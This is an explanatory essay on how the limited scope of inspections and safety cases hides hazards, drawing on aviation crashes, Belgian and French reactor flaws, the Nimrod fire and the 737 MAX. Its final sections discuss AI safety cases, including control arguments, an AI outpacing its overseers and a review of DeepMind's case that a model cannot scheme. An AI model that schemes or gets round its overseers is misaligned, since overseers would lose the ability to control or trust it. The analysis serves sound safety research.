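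UPS could have done more. One of the failures reported to Boeing soon after the first letter was on a UPS aircraft, so the airline had its own evidence that races could break. But it had little reason to spend money on a check that the manufacturer described as unnecessary for safety, and only Boeing had collected the reports of bent and cracked lugs. Boeing therefore seems more responsible, though the NTSB may conclude otherwise. Each company also has an interest in its own account, since Boeing and other parties are being sued over the crash.

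The recommended check also might not have saved this aircraft. Under UPS's schedule, mechanics would have last done the check in October 2021 and not been due to repeat it until 2027. They could have found the fault only if the race had already split and moved by 2021, and no one has established when it split.

The FAA could have ended this ambiguity with a directive, but it relied heavily on Boeing's account of the risk. Brian Knaup, who manages the relevant FAA branch, testified that Boeing submits about 4,000 safety reports a year. About half concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 of these lead to directives. With so many reports, the FAA is unlikely to reanalyze from scratch one that the manufacturer has already marked as "not a safety issue."

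### Postponing the test of the lugs

Because the lugs were principal structural elements, they also required a non-destructive test more thorough than a visual check. MD-11 operators originally had to do the first test by a threshold of 19,900 flight cycles. In 2014 Boeing applied to raise the thresholds for 104 of the aircraft's principal structural elements, and the FAA approved 29,260 cycles for the lugs. The change let airlines do more of their major maintenance at one time and keep aircraft out of service for less time.

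Boeing supported the request by calculating fatigue life from the aircraft's certification data. The FAA relies on applicants for data in such requests, as it did for much of the Boeing 737 MAX's safety assessment. AVweb lists five race failures that occurred before the request, all at fewer cycles than the original threshold. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said at the hearing that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures".

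| Flight cycles | Event |
|---|---|
| 6,058 | Discovery of a broken race and cracked lug, September 2007 |
| 13,650 | Highest count among the five race failures before Boeing's request |
| 19,900 | Original threshold for testing the lugs |
| 21,043 | Crash of Flight 2976 |
| 29,260 | Threshold after the extension |

The NTSB reports that the accident aircraft had flown 21,043 cycles and that mechanics had not done the test, which was due at 29,200. The aircraft was therefore 1,143 cycles past the original threshold but more than 8,000 short of the new one. Without the extension, UPS would have had to test the lugs before the crash.

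That test could have found fatigue cracks in the lugs if they already existed and were large enough to detect. The NTSB has not said when the cracks began. The FAA certified the MD-11 in 1990, so this aircraft must have averaged at least 600 flights a year. At that rate, it would have reached 19,900 cycles no more than about two years before the crash. A test then would have had a reasonable chance of finding cracks. If UPS had done the test early, during the October 2021 maintenance visit, the cracks would have had another four years to start and grow before the crash.

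The test was also meant for the lugs, so it might have missed a cracked race beside them. In one of the incidents reported to Boeing after the 2008 letter, an eddy-current test found no cracks in lugs that had already bent apart. Mechanics might still have noticed a broken race by chance while preparing the lugs for the test, especially if they removed the engine.

Even the original threshold was too late for this type of failure. The lug in the 2007 case cracked at less than a third of 19,900 cycles. The fatigue calculation presumably assumed an intact bearing, since neither Boeing nor the FAA knew of the bearing problem when the aircraft was certified. If so, it overstated how long a lug would last next to a broken bearing. The extension removed a chance to prevent this crash, but restoring the old threshold would still have left aircraft with early bearing failures unprotected for thousands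 of flights.

### Who knew about the earlier failures

The NTSB found ten earlier cases of broken bearing races on other MD-11s. Operators reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both. Neither received a report of the most recent case, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022.

A failure in August 2007 shows how this could happen. FedEx reported a broken race to the FAA, and Boeing approved the replacement of the bearing as a major repair, but investigators found no evidence that Boeing knew the old bearing had broken. When Boeing considered the cracked lug on the other operator's aircraft a month later, it may not have known that a similar race had just failed at FedEx.

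Boeing formally reviewed only two of the ten incidents through its safety process, and it treated the second as an extension of the first. Its agreement with the FAA allowed this at the time. Under the current process, similar incidents would lead to separate cases, which could prompt the FAA to investigate on its own initiative.

NTSB member Tom Chapman said that operators should have reported all ten failures to the FAA. FAA officials testified that the four reports they received, spread over many years, were not enough to show a trend. Inconsistent names for the same part also made their database harder to search, according to AVweb's report on the hearing's first day. UPS said it had heard nothing more from Boeing about bearing failures after 2011.

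The bearings probably broke more often than the ten reports indicate. When UPS inspected its 26 remaining MD-11s after the crash, it found that three of them, about one in nine, had broken bearing races that its routine maintenance had not detected. Lee (2026), in *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs*, reported that on all three the race had moved out of its hole, which is the sign the maintenance manual told mechanics to look for. Other inspections found the same fault on a DC-10.

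The FAA acted much faster after the crash. It prohibited MD-11 flights on 8 November 2025, four days after the accident, until operators had inspected and repaired the aircraft, and extended the order to the DC-10 six days later. FedEx began flying its MD-11s again in May 2026, while UPS retired its fleet. According to Flying Magazine, operators must now inspect the lugs every 450 cycles and replace the redesigned bearings every 4,000 cycles, well before the 6,058 cycles at which the mechanics found the cracked lug in 2007.

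## Flaws outside the inspected zone or of an unexpected kind

On the MD-11, a manufacturer's classification kept inspectors from closely examining a part that could crack. Two nuclear cases show other ways an inspection's scope can leave a flaw undetected. In Belgium, inspectors examined the right component for 30 years, but only near its welds. In France, inspectors examined the right kind of pipes but were looking for a different type of crack from the one that had formed.

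### The flakes at Doel 3 and Tihange 2

A reactor pressure vessel is the steel container around a reactor's core. Doel 3 and Tihange 2, two Belgian reactors run by Electrabel, started up in 1982 and 1983 with vessels of identical design. Each vessel consists of forged steel rings about 20 centimetres thick, welded together and lined with a thin layer of stainless steel called the cladding. According to *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2013), a note from Belgium's nuclear regulator, FANC, the plants' safety studies do not cover the failure of a vessel, so safety depends on preventing it.

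In June 2012 Electrabel inspected Doel 3 for small cracks just beneath the cladding, a defect known from the French plant at Tricastin. It found none, but its equipment recorded thousands of other indications, echoes that may come from a flaw. In July it used probes that could examine the whole thickness of the wall and found many more indications deeper in the steel. Tihange 2 had the same problem, with fewer indications.

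Almost every expert who examined the evidence concluded that these were hydrogen flakes. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2013), describes how they form. Molten steel holds more dissolved hydrogen than solid steel, so as an ingot cools, hydrogen comes out of solution and collects as gas at impurities and voids. Together, the gas pressure and cooling stresses can tear the metal open. Forging stretches the impurities parallel to the surface of the ring, and the flakes usually lie the same way. Electrabel's *Hydrogen inclusions* gives their average length as 12 to 16 millimetres and compares their thickness to that of cigarette paper.

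### Why routine inspections left that steel out

The usual inspection zone comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code, which Belgium follows, not from Electrabel. The code requires periodic inspection of a vessel's welds and a narrow band of steel beside them. The NRC notes that nobody should expect such an inspection to find flakes like these.

WENRA (2017), the association of western European nuclear regulators, explains why inspections after assembly concentrate on the welds. Manufacturers test the full volume of each ring with ultrasound before assembly, generally at least a month after forging because flakes can take weeks to appear, and they discard rings with clear signs of flaking. Welding can then introduce new flaws, but nobody expects the rest of the steel to change.

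This argument depends on the first test having worked. In *Doel 3* (2013), FANC's International Expert Review Board, a panel of outside experts, judged that the ultrasonic equipment of the 1970s should have been able to detect the flakes. Inspectors at the time had rejected other parts because of flakes, yet the final manufacturing reports do not mention any in the rings that went into the reactors. WENRA found that one intermediate report for Doel 3 recorded a large zone of indications in the upper ring. No one has explained the discrepancy. In *Material Problems in Reactor Pressure Vessels* (2018), Tweer and Renneberg argue that fraud can't be excluded, though they offer no direct evidence of it. For three decades, the first test was the only evidence that the rings were sound, and weld inspections could not have exposed its failure.

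A wider scope was practical, since inspectors of Soviet-designed reactors in Bulgaria, Slovakia and the Czech Republic already checked some of the steel away from the welds, from both inside and outside the vessel. But the usual assumption seems to have held for most vessels. After the Belgian discovery, most countries that carried out extra inspections found nothing resembling flakes, although some reported indications that needed further analysis.

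### Why an ultrasonic beam misses a flaw

A flat flaw reflects an ultrasonic pulse much as a mirror reflects light, so the echo returns to the probe only if the beam meets the flaw nearly at right angles. If the beam goes straight down and the flaw is tilted by an angle θ, the echo leaves at an angle of 2θ to the beam. For a flaw at depth d, the centre of the echo reaches the surface at a distance from the probe of

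x = d tan(2θ)

For a flaw 100 millimetres below the surface, a tilt of 5° moves the echo 18 millimetres to the side, and a tilt of 16° moves it 62 millimetres. The probe may still receive some sound from the flaw's edges or from the fringe of the beam, but this sound will be weaker. A straight beam hits only the edge of a crack that runs at right angles to the surface.

Inspectors use straight beams for flaws parallel to the surface and angled beams for cracks that run into the wall. The first inspection at Doel 3 used an angled beam focused near the cladding. WENRA says this inspection detected the flakes by accident and picked up only a small part of them, those relatively close to the cladding.

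A flaw's position affects whether a probe detects it, because the probe is most sensitive over a limited range of depths. The strong echo from the surface can hide a flaw just below it, and one flaw can block the sound from reaching another behind it. The material also affects detection. Welds in stainless steel pipes have large, elongated grains, and sound travels through them at different speeds in different directions. This bends the beam, so an echo may seem to come from the wrong place. The grains also scatter sound back to the probe as noise.

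Finally, someone has to decide which echoes to report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections* describes cracks that workers discovered at an American plant in 2007. Analysts went back to the data from 1999 and 2005 and found signs of the cracks in both sets. Earlier analysts had taken these signs for something else, such as noise.

### How the count rose in 2014

FANC allowed both reactors to restart in June 2013, on condition that Electrabel complete a formal test of its ultrasonic method. Electrabel used a block from a steam generator shell, known as VB395, that the manufacturer Areva had rejected because it contained flakes. Engineers measured the flakes with ultrasound, then cut about 100 of them open to find their true size.

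In January 2013 the expert board wrote that, in early results from VB395, ultrasound overestimated the size of most flakes, which would make the safety calculations cautious. But FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015) reports that by February 2014 fuller trials had shown that the method undersized a significant number of flakes. The software placed the edge of a flake where the echo fell to half its peak strength, so it could leave out parts that reflected weakly. The method also failed to detect, with the required confidence, flakes tilted by up to 16°, especially at the far end of each probe's range.

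Electrabel corrected the sizing, lowered the threshold for reporting an echo and replaced one probe with a more sensitive one. Tweer and Renneberg reproduce the company's figures from before and after these changes.

| | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Indications at Doel 3 | 8,062 | 13,047 |
| Indications at Tihange 2 | 2,011 | 3,149 |
| Longest indication at Doel 3 | 68 mm | 179 mm |
| Longest indication at Tihange 2 | 38 mm | 155 mm |

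The total number of indications rose by about 60%, and the additional ones lay in the same zones as the old ones. The length of the longest indication grew so much partly because the new method merged neighbouring flakes that it couldn't separate. To check whether the flakes themselves had grown, Electrabel analysed the raw data from both years with the same settings and found no change. FANC accepted this but said that the reactors had run for too short a time between the inspections to settle the matter, and it ordered more inspections.

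Those inspections, in 2016 and 2017, recorded about 300 more indications at Doel 3 and 70 more at Tihange 2. FANC concluded that no new flakes had formed and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, attributed the additional indications to changes in inspection conditions. Tweer and Renneberg object that any growth smaller than the measurement error would go unnoticed, and that FANC never stated how large that error was. The objection is fair, but only slow growth could have been missed this way. Electrabel says no inspection up to the reactors' final shutdown showed any growth.

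### How the regulator judged the vessels safe

Electrabel had to show that the vessels were strong enough with the flakes in them. Its engineers treated each flake or cluster as a crack, calculated the force that would drive it open in normal operation and in accidents, and compared that force with the toughness of the steel. The orientation of the flakes helped, because pressure mainly stretches the wall along its surface, which does little to open a flaw parallel to the surface.

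A deliberately pessimistic calculation cleared more than 99.75% of the flaw configurations, and a more detailed one cleared the rest. FANC also commissioned *ORNL Evaluation of Electrabel Safety Cases for Doel 3 / Tihange 2* from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, whose own calculations cleared 99.97% at the first stage. In November 2015 FANC allowed both reactors to run until they were 40 years old, with inspections at least every three years after the first follow-up.

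The toughness of the steel was harder to establish. Neutrons from the core make a vessel more brittle over time, and in March 2014 irradiated samples of VB395 were much more brittle than predicted. Electrabel shut both reactors down again. Flaked steel from a German forging behaved as expected, so FANC concluded that VB395 was unusual and that flakes were probably not the cause, but nobody identified the actual cause. As a precaution, Electrabel included the extra brittleness in its calculations. Electrabel's *Safety Case 2015* (2015) adds that the company would permanently heat Doel 3's emergency cooling water above 40°C, to reduce the stress if cold water hit the hot wall.

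The reviewers also had limited scopes. FANC asked Oak Ridge to examine every step of the safety case except the ultrasonic inspections and the tests of the ultrasonic method. A second panel, the International Expert Review Board (*Doel 3*, 2015), advised on toughness and assumed that Electrabel had described the flaws correctly or cautiously. FANC's technical subsidiary and an authorised inspection company did review the ultrasonic work. Even so, Oak Ridge based its independent calculations on a map of flaws that it had no mandate to check.

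Eight of the second panel's nine members accepted Electrabel's approach. The ninth had a major concern about the estimate of the steel's original toughness, because no one had tested samples from the most heavily flaked part of Doel 3. Two corrosion specialists, Walter Bogaerts and Digby Macdonald, proposed that hydrogen from the reactor's water could enter the steel and enlarge the flakes. FANC rejected this after consulting other experts. Electrabel, quoted in FANC (2015), argued that the flakes would need both enough hydrogen and enough stress across them to grow, and that the stress was low.

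Tweer and Renneberg object more broadly that steel with thousands of flaws would not have qualified for a reactor vessel. They are probably right, given that manufacturers scrap flaked rings. But FANC was deciding whether two existing vessels could bear their loads, and the calculations seem to be stronger evidence on that question than the critics' doubts.

### Stress corrosion in French pipes

The French cracks were in pipes that connect a reactor's main cooling circuit to two other systems, one that injects water in an emergency and one that removes leftover heat after shutdown. According to the trade magazine Operations Engineer, periodic ultrasonic inspections of these pipes were originally meant to detect thermal fatigue, in which repeated heating and cooling makes cracks grow. The French cracks came from stress corrosion, in which steady tension and chemical attack by the water together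 open a crack, even without changes in temperature. In this case, the cracks followed the boundaries between the metal's grains.

EDF, which runs France's reactors, identified stress corrosion at Civaux 1 in late 2021. WENRA's *Recommendations Following the Discovery of Intergranular Stress Corrosion Cracks* (2023) emphasises that this type of damage was unexpected. An inspection programme designed for thermal fatigue concentrates on places where hot and cold water meet, but stress corrosion can attack welds elsewhere. The inspection method also needed improvement. According to the French regulator, ASN, EDF developed an ultrasonic process in 2022 that could measure the depth of the cracks.

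EDF couldn't inspect everything at once, so it ranked the pipes by risk. Its early examinations suggested that the layout of the pipes and the resulting stresses were the main causes, so it gave priority to its largest reactors and some of the next size down. ASN approved this strategy in July 2022.

Early in 2023, EDF found a deep crack at Penly 1 in an emergency injection pipe that it had considered not susceptible to stress corrosion, partly because of the pipe's geometry. ASN's *Stress corrosion* (2023) reports that the crack was 155 millimetres long, about a quarter of the way around the pipe, and up to 23 millimetres deep in a wall 27 millimetres thick. Slides from an NRC meeting (2024) put the critical depth, beyond which a crack could threaten the pipe's integrity, at about 5 to 7 millimetres. The pipe had not broken, which suggests that this estimate is cautious, but ASN said that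 the pipe's strength could no longer be demonstrated.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that builders repaired the weld beside the crack twice during construction, first to correct the alignment of the pipe sections and then to correct a problem with the weld itself. In such a repair, workers grind out metal and fill the gap with molten steel. The steel shrinks as it cools while the surrounding pipe resists, which can leave the metal under permanent tension. ASN thought the repairs could have had this effect, and EDF called it the probable cause of the crack. The ranking had accounted for stress from the pipe's layout but had given too little weight to stress from repairs.

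Inspectors looking for one type of crack can find another. While checking pipes for stress corrosion, EDF found thermal fatigue cracks at Penly 2 and Cattenom 3, the deeper of which was 12 millimetres. *Inter-Granular Stress Corrosion Cracking in the Heat Affected Zone* (Terachi, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) describes a crack similar to the French ones, 4.4 millimetres deep, that a routine inspection detected in another type of reactor pipe. The greater danger seems to be that the expected type of flaw determines which welds inspectors examine.

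After Penly 1, EDF accelerated its checks of repaired welds. In March 2023 it told ASN that it would inspect more than 90% of the highest-priority welds by the end of the year. By the end of June it had done more than 200 laboratory analyses and 500 ultrasonic tests, according to IRSN (2026), which was then ASN's technical adviser. WENRA counted more than 60 stress corrosion cracks deeper than 2 millimetres by November 2023.

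ASN reported that EDF planned to extend the checks to repaired welds on other connected pipes in 2024 and to finish examining both auxiliary systems on all its reactors by the end of 2025. If EDF kept to that schedule, it took about four years after the discovery at Civaux to check every French reactor.

### Places no probe can reach

Some steel goes unexamined even within the intended scope. At Loviisa 2 in Finland, concrete structures blocked the probes, and inspectors covered about 90% of the planned area. At Doel 3, four brackets welded to the inside of the lower ring prevented ultrasonic inspection of the steel behind them, so Electrabel could not rule out flakes there.

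It argued instead that the brackets would protect any such flakes from dangerous stress. It also examined the cladding around them by eye in May 2014 and found no damage. FANC accepted this, although a visual check can reveal only surface damage, and flakes lie inside the steel.

Before the 2013 restart, Electrabel had also raised the pressure in both vessels slightly above the design limit while sensors recorded any sound of cracks growing. Such a test can give evidence about places that probes can't reach. But it doesn't reproduce the sudden cooling of an accident, and FANC said only that the test was meant to show that the vessels had no unexpected condition.

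Another safeguard is to design the plant to survive a failure. Penly 1's safety case allowed for the rupture of one of its injection pipes, whereas the Belgian plants had no equivalent protection against the failure of a vessel. Operators also monitor reactors for leaks, but a crack leaks only once it has gone all the way through the wall. At Penly 1, four millimetres of steel remained at the crack's deepest point, so leak monitoring would have given no warning. A crack that is deep over a long stretch is especially worrying because the pipe could break before a small leak reveals it.

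Sampling can test whether the unexamined steel resembles the examined steel. EDF searched most of its reactor vessels for flakes only in the first 80 millimetres of the wall and selected six to examine through the full thickness. The 80-millimetre limit was reasonable because the Belgian flakes were most concentrated between 10 and 50 millimetres deep. A small random sample is less likely to find rare flaws, and would probably have missed a weld as unusual as the one at Penly 1.

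The most reliable check is to cut the part out and examine it in a laboratory, as EDF did with many of its pipes. The replacement part and its welds can have flaws of their own, however. Nobody can do this to a vessel that has to return to service, so Electrabel had to rely on substitutes such as VB395.

### The case for a limited scope

Inspecting more pipes exposes workers to more radiation, because they have to remove insulation, prepare the weld and position equipment close to pipes that have carried radioactive water. They receive this dose even though the chance of finding a serious crack at any one weld may be tiny. Radiation exposure is a weaker reason to limit inspections of reactor vessels, which inspectors can examine with remotely operated machines.

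Extra inspections can also be very expensive, mainly because a reactor may have to shut down if they find a flaw. Doel 3 was out of service for nearly three years in total over flaws that FANC eventually judged harmless. In France, EDF stopped about a dozen reactors to replace cracked pipes, and its nuclear output in 2022 fell to its lowest since 1988, according to Energy Connects' *EDF Told to Review Reactor-Check Program After Penly Crack Found*. EDF had good reason to replace those pipes, but the prospect of such shutdowns might make an operator hesitate to search for problems it doesn't expect.

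False alarms add to the dose and the cost. Suppose 10 of 2,000 welds are cracked, and an inspection detects 90% of cracks but falsely flags 5% of sound welds. Inspecting every weld would find nine cracks and produce about 100 false alarms. If engineers could pick out 200 welds that contained eight of the ten cracks, they would find about seven cracks with only about ten false alarms. But if they chose no better than chance, those 200 welds would contain only one crack on average. Raising the threshold for reporting an echo would also reduce false alarms, at the risk of missing real cracks.

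## How the boundaries of a safety case hide hazards

An inspection is only part of the evidence that a system is safe. In its safety cases for the Belgian reactors, Electrabel combined inspection results with stress calculations and toughness tests. A reviewer can check every step of such a case and still miss a hazard outside the scope the company set.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. A safety case starts with a top-level claim that the system is acceptably safe, and describes the context, meaning the setting and use to which the claim applies. Its author then divides the claim into smaller ones that are easier to support, often one for each hazard. Evidence such as test results supports the smallest claims, and arguments explain why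 it does and why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. Assumptions are statements taken as true without proof. Many authors draw the structure as a tree, using a standard notation such as Goal Structuring Notation or Claims, Arguments, Evidence.

Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard, and define risk as the probability of the harm combined with its severity. They record hazards in a hazard log, eliminate the ones they can and reduce the risk from the rest. Someone must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, called residual risk. British regulators generally ask whether it is as low as reasonably practicable, which lets a company stop reducing the risk when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This work starts from the hazard log, so a hazard missing from the log gets no attention.

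Suppose a company writes a safety case for a robot cart that moves goods around a warehouse.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The cart will not seriously injure anyone |
| Context | One warehouse with trained staff, at speeds up to 2 metres per second |
| Argument | The cart could hit someone, drop its load or catch fire, and the company has controlled all three hazards |
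| Evidence on collisions | In 500 tests, the cart detected a person 0.8 metres ahead and stopped in time |
| Assumption | The floor is dry |

If the brakes lock the wheels, a cart travelling at speed v stops in a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ measures the friction between the wheels and the floor, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At full speed the cart stops in 0.34 metres on a dry floor with μ = 0.6. On a wet floor with μ = 0.2 it needs 1.02 metres, so it would hit the person.

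Because the company assumed a dry floor, it had no reason to list skidding as a hazard, test for it or design against it. A reviewer could repeat all 500 tests and check every calculation without discovering that the floor is sometimes wet, but one who visited the warehouse and saw someone mopping would notice the problem at once. The company was right to write the assumption down, since no author can examine every circumstance and others can check a written assumption. It could also enforce the assumption by requiring the carts to stop during cleaning.

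### The Nimrod's open hazards

RAF Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review of the accident, attributed the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). According to *Nimrod Review*, an online summary, an earlier board of inquiry had linked the leak to air-to-air refuelling.

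The aircraft had a safety case that was supposed to identify such dangers. As Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) records, the defence company BAE Systems drew it up with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Between 2001 and 2004, BAE first inspected the aircraft zone by zone to list the hazards, then assessed them and looked for ways to reduce the risk.

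BAE didn't finish the second phase of the Nimrod safety case. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's criticism that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One was Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire at the duct that ignited the fuel on XV230. BAE had listed this hazard but never properly assessed it. Yet at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task and they could sign it off.

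Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ then supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, had the scope to find the problem but didn't do the necessary checks. Counting the open entries would have shown that something was wrong, and that hardly required an engineer.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying (quoted in Bruxelles2, 2009). People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. A long record without such a fire is evidence that one is unlikely on any given flight, but it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. The purpose of the safety case was to find dangers that routine flying had not yet exposed.

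In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. Haddon-Cave said in December 2009 that the government had accepted 80 of his review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. He had also proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases", which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes as short, home-grown and easy to understand. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry later considered and rejected that idea.

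### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

In American aircraft certification, the manufacturer shows that it meets detailed FAA requirements and usually doesn't write a single overall safety case. It still has to make assumptions about how people will use the aircraft. For the 737 MAX, Boeing made an assumption about how pilots would respond to a fault in MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. False readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

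Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it promptly, as they would with other faults that move the tail's horizontal stabiliser. In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by activating MCAS alone, without simulating a sensor fault that could cause it to activate. The test pilots therefore didn't face the other alarms that such a fault would set off, whereas the crews on the accident flights had to deal with several at once.

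Because Boeing expected pilots to cope, it rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic. FAA rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, but they are less strict about failures with a lower rating, so Boeing could let MCAS rely on one sensor. The FAA (2022) later listed that sensor among the aircraft's safety issues, along with the software's ability to repeat its commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser. A judgement about how serious a failure would be similarly affected inspections of the MD-11's bearings before the crash of UPS Flight 2976.

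During certification, Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more power to push the nose down. The FAA commissioned an outside panel, with members from NASA and from regulators in Europe, China, Brazil and elsewhere, to examine how it had approved the system. The panel concluded that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* adds that Boeing's technical description lacked full details of when the system activated and how far it could push the nose down.

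Reuters quotes the panel's finding that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". A reviewer given separate accounts of its parts would have struggled to see how one bad sensor, repeated commands and a busy crew could combine. AIN (2019) reports the panel's finding that the FAA was not aware enough of MCAS, or involved enough, to properly assess Boeing's proposed certification activities. This differs from QinetiQ's failure because QinetiQ could have read what it needed, whereas the FAA would have had to ask for information it may not have known existed.

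The cover letter to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that the panel's own scope initially covered only the certification process. The panel's charter let the co-chairs expand that scope, and they did so to make recommendations about what happens after certification.

### Confirmation bias and defeaters

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People asked to argue that a system is safe will naturally collect reasons to think so. A regulator who reads their argument may then adopt the same mindset when they should be trying to prove it wrong. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* makes a related complaint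 about a "Paperwork Culture", citing the Nimrod as an example, in which employees spend their time on elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so.

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin disagreed on a mailing list for safety engineers. In the thread *NYTimes* (2014), he asked why, if the bias was such a big problem, it didn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, he added that some companies present the same arguments about the same equipment under both systems of regulation, and that he had seen no systematic difference in how people assessed them. He also pointed out that a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety has many flaws.

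The 737 MAX complicates both positions. Boeing made a mistaken assumption, and the FAA missed it, under the kind of regulation that was supposed to be less vulnerable. This suggests that abolishing safety cases would not remove the problem. But the panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did certification work for the FAA. This weakens Ladkin's example, because pressure from an employer isn't the same as confirmation bias, though it can have the same result.

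Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who work on safety cases, reject some of the criticisms, such as the claim that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. None of these writers cites a controlled comparison of accident rates under the two approaches, which would be hard to arrange, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

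One response to the bias is to make people search for defeaters, which are reasons a claim may be false or the evidence may not support it. For the warehouse cart, "the cleaners mop the floor while the carts are running" is a defeater of the first kind, and "the company did all 500 tests with new tyres" is one of the second. In Assurance 2.0, a method introduced by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the safety case's writers look for defeaters throughout the argument and try to resolve each one. They should be confident in the conclusion only when no remaining credible doubt could change it. If such a doubt remains, someone has to assess the risk and explicitly accept it.

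*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked AI safety case with a table of at least 18 defeaters. One is that an AI system might act faster than its overseers can respond, even if it is poor at hiding. The authors rate this defeater as high in importance and mark it "Acknowledged, unresolved". They add that open entries are not evidence that the case will fail. This is reasonable, because treating every open entry as a failure would encourage authors to leave out awkward ones. But the Nimrod's log also had open entries, which were useful only if someone followed them up before the aircraft flew.

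A search for defeaters also tends to stay within the document, because each defeater attaches to something the author wrote. It is therefore better suited to finding weak claims than hazards the document omits. To find omitted hazards, reviewers can list hazards themselves before they read the developer's list, or write a counter-case, which is a structured argument that the system has not been shown to be safe.

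### Templates for AI safety cases

AI companies and researchers began adapting safety cases in earnest in 2024. Much of the later work builds on a framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who described four kinds of argument a developer could make, each based on a different aspect of the model or its surroundings.

| Type | The developer argues that the model | The developer relies on |
|---|---|---|
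| Inability | could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Tests that bring out the model's full ability |
| Control | could not get past the safeguards around it | Safeguards that work in real use as they did in tests |
| Trustworthiness | would not cause a catastrophe although it could | Good behaviour in tests continuing in real use |
| Deference | is safe in the judgement of a trusted AI adviser | An adviser that is competent and honest |

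For a weak model, inability is probably the easiest of these to argue, because the developer does not have to address the model's goals. It becomes harder to argue as models improve.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of its content. In other industries, a safety case covers a system from early design until it goes out of use. AI developers' safety cases mostly cover the decision to release a finished model. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. In many AI safety cases, by contrast, developers come close to arguing that a model is safe because they looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Training decisions that could have introduced a hazard then get little scrutiny.

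Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards count. Clymer's framework concentrates on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which excludes lesser harms such as the psychological effects of a chatbot that flatters its users. Feakins and colleagues point out that the same fault in a model's goals could cause either kind of harm. If developers list only catastrophes, they may ignore a fault until it causes one. But a safety case that covered every possible harm from a general-purpose model would be enormous, and a developer could spend so long on minor harms that it neglected the worst ones. A narrow case seems acceptable if its title and top-level claim make the limits plain, and if somebody is responsible for the hazards outside those limits.

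### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit AI safety cases. It addressed whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims its developer didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes an outside review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked largely from published documents.

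DeepMind's argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the setting in which it operates. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. If H means that the model can cause severe harm, S that it has the stealth and A that it has the awareness, the argument is

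H → (S and A)
not S, or not A
therefore not H

The logic is valid, so the conclusion is true if both premises are. But DeepMind's tests measured only stealth and awareness, which bear on the second premise. If a model can cause severe harm without one of these abilities, even perfect tests of them would not detect the danger.

To support the first premise, DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops nearly all human employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do it. The safety case diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short passage comparing the model to employees. They offered two counterexamples in which severe harm occurred without anyone needing to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows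 computers and may have cost Britain alone the equivalent of more than $2 billion. In August 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

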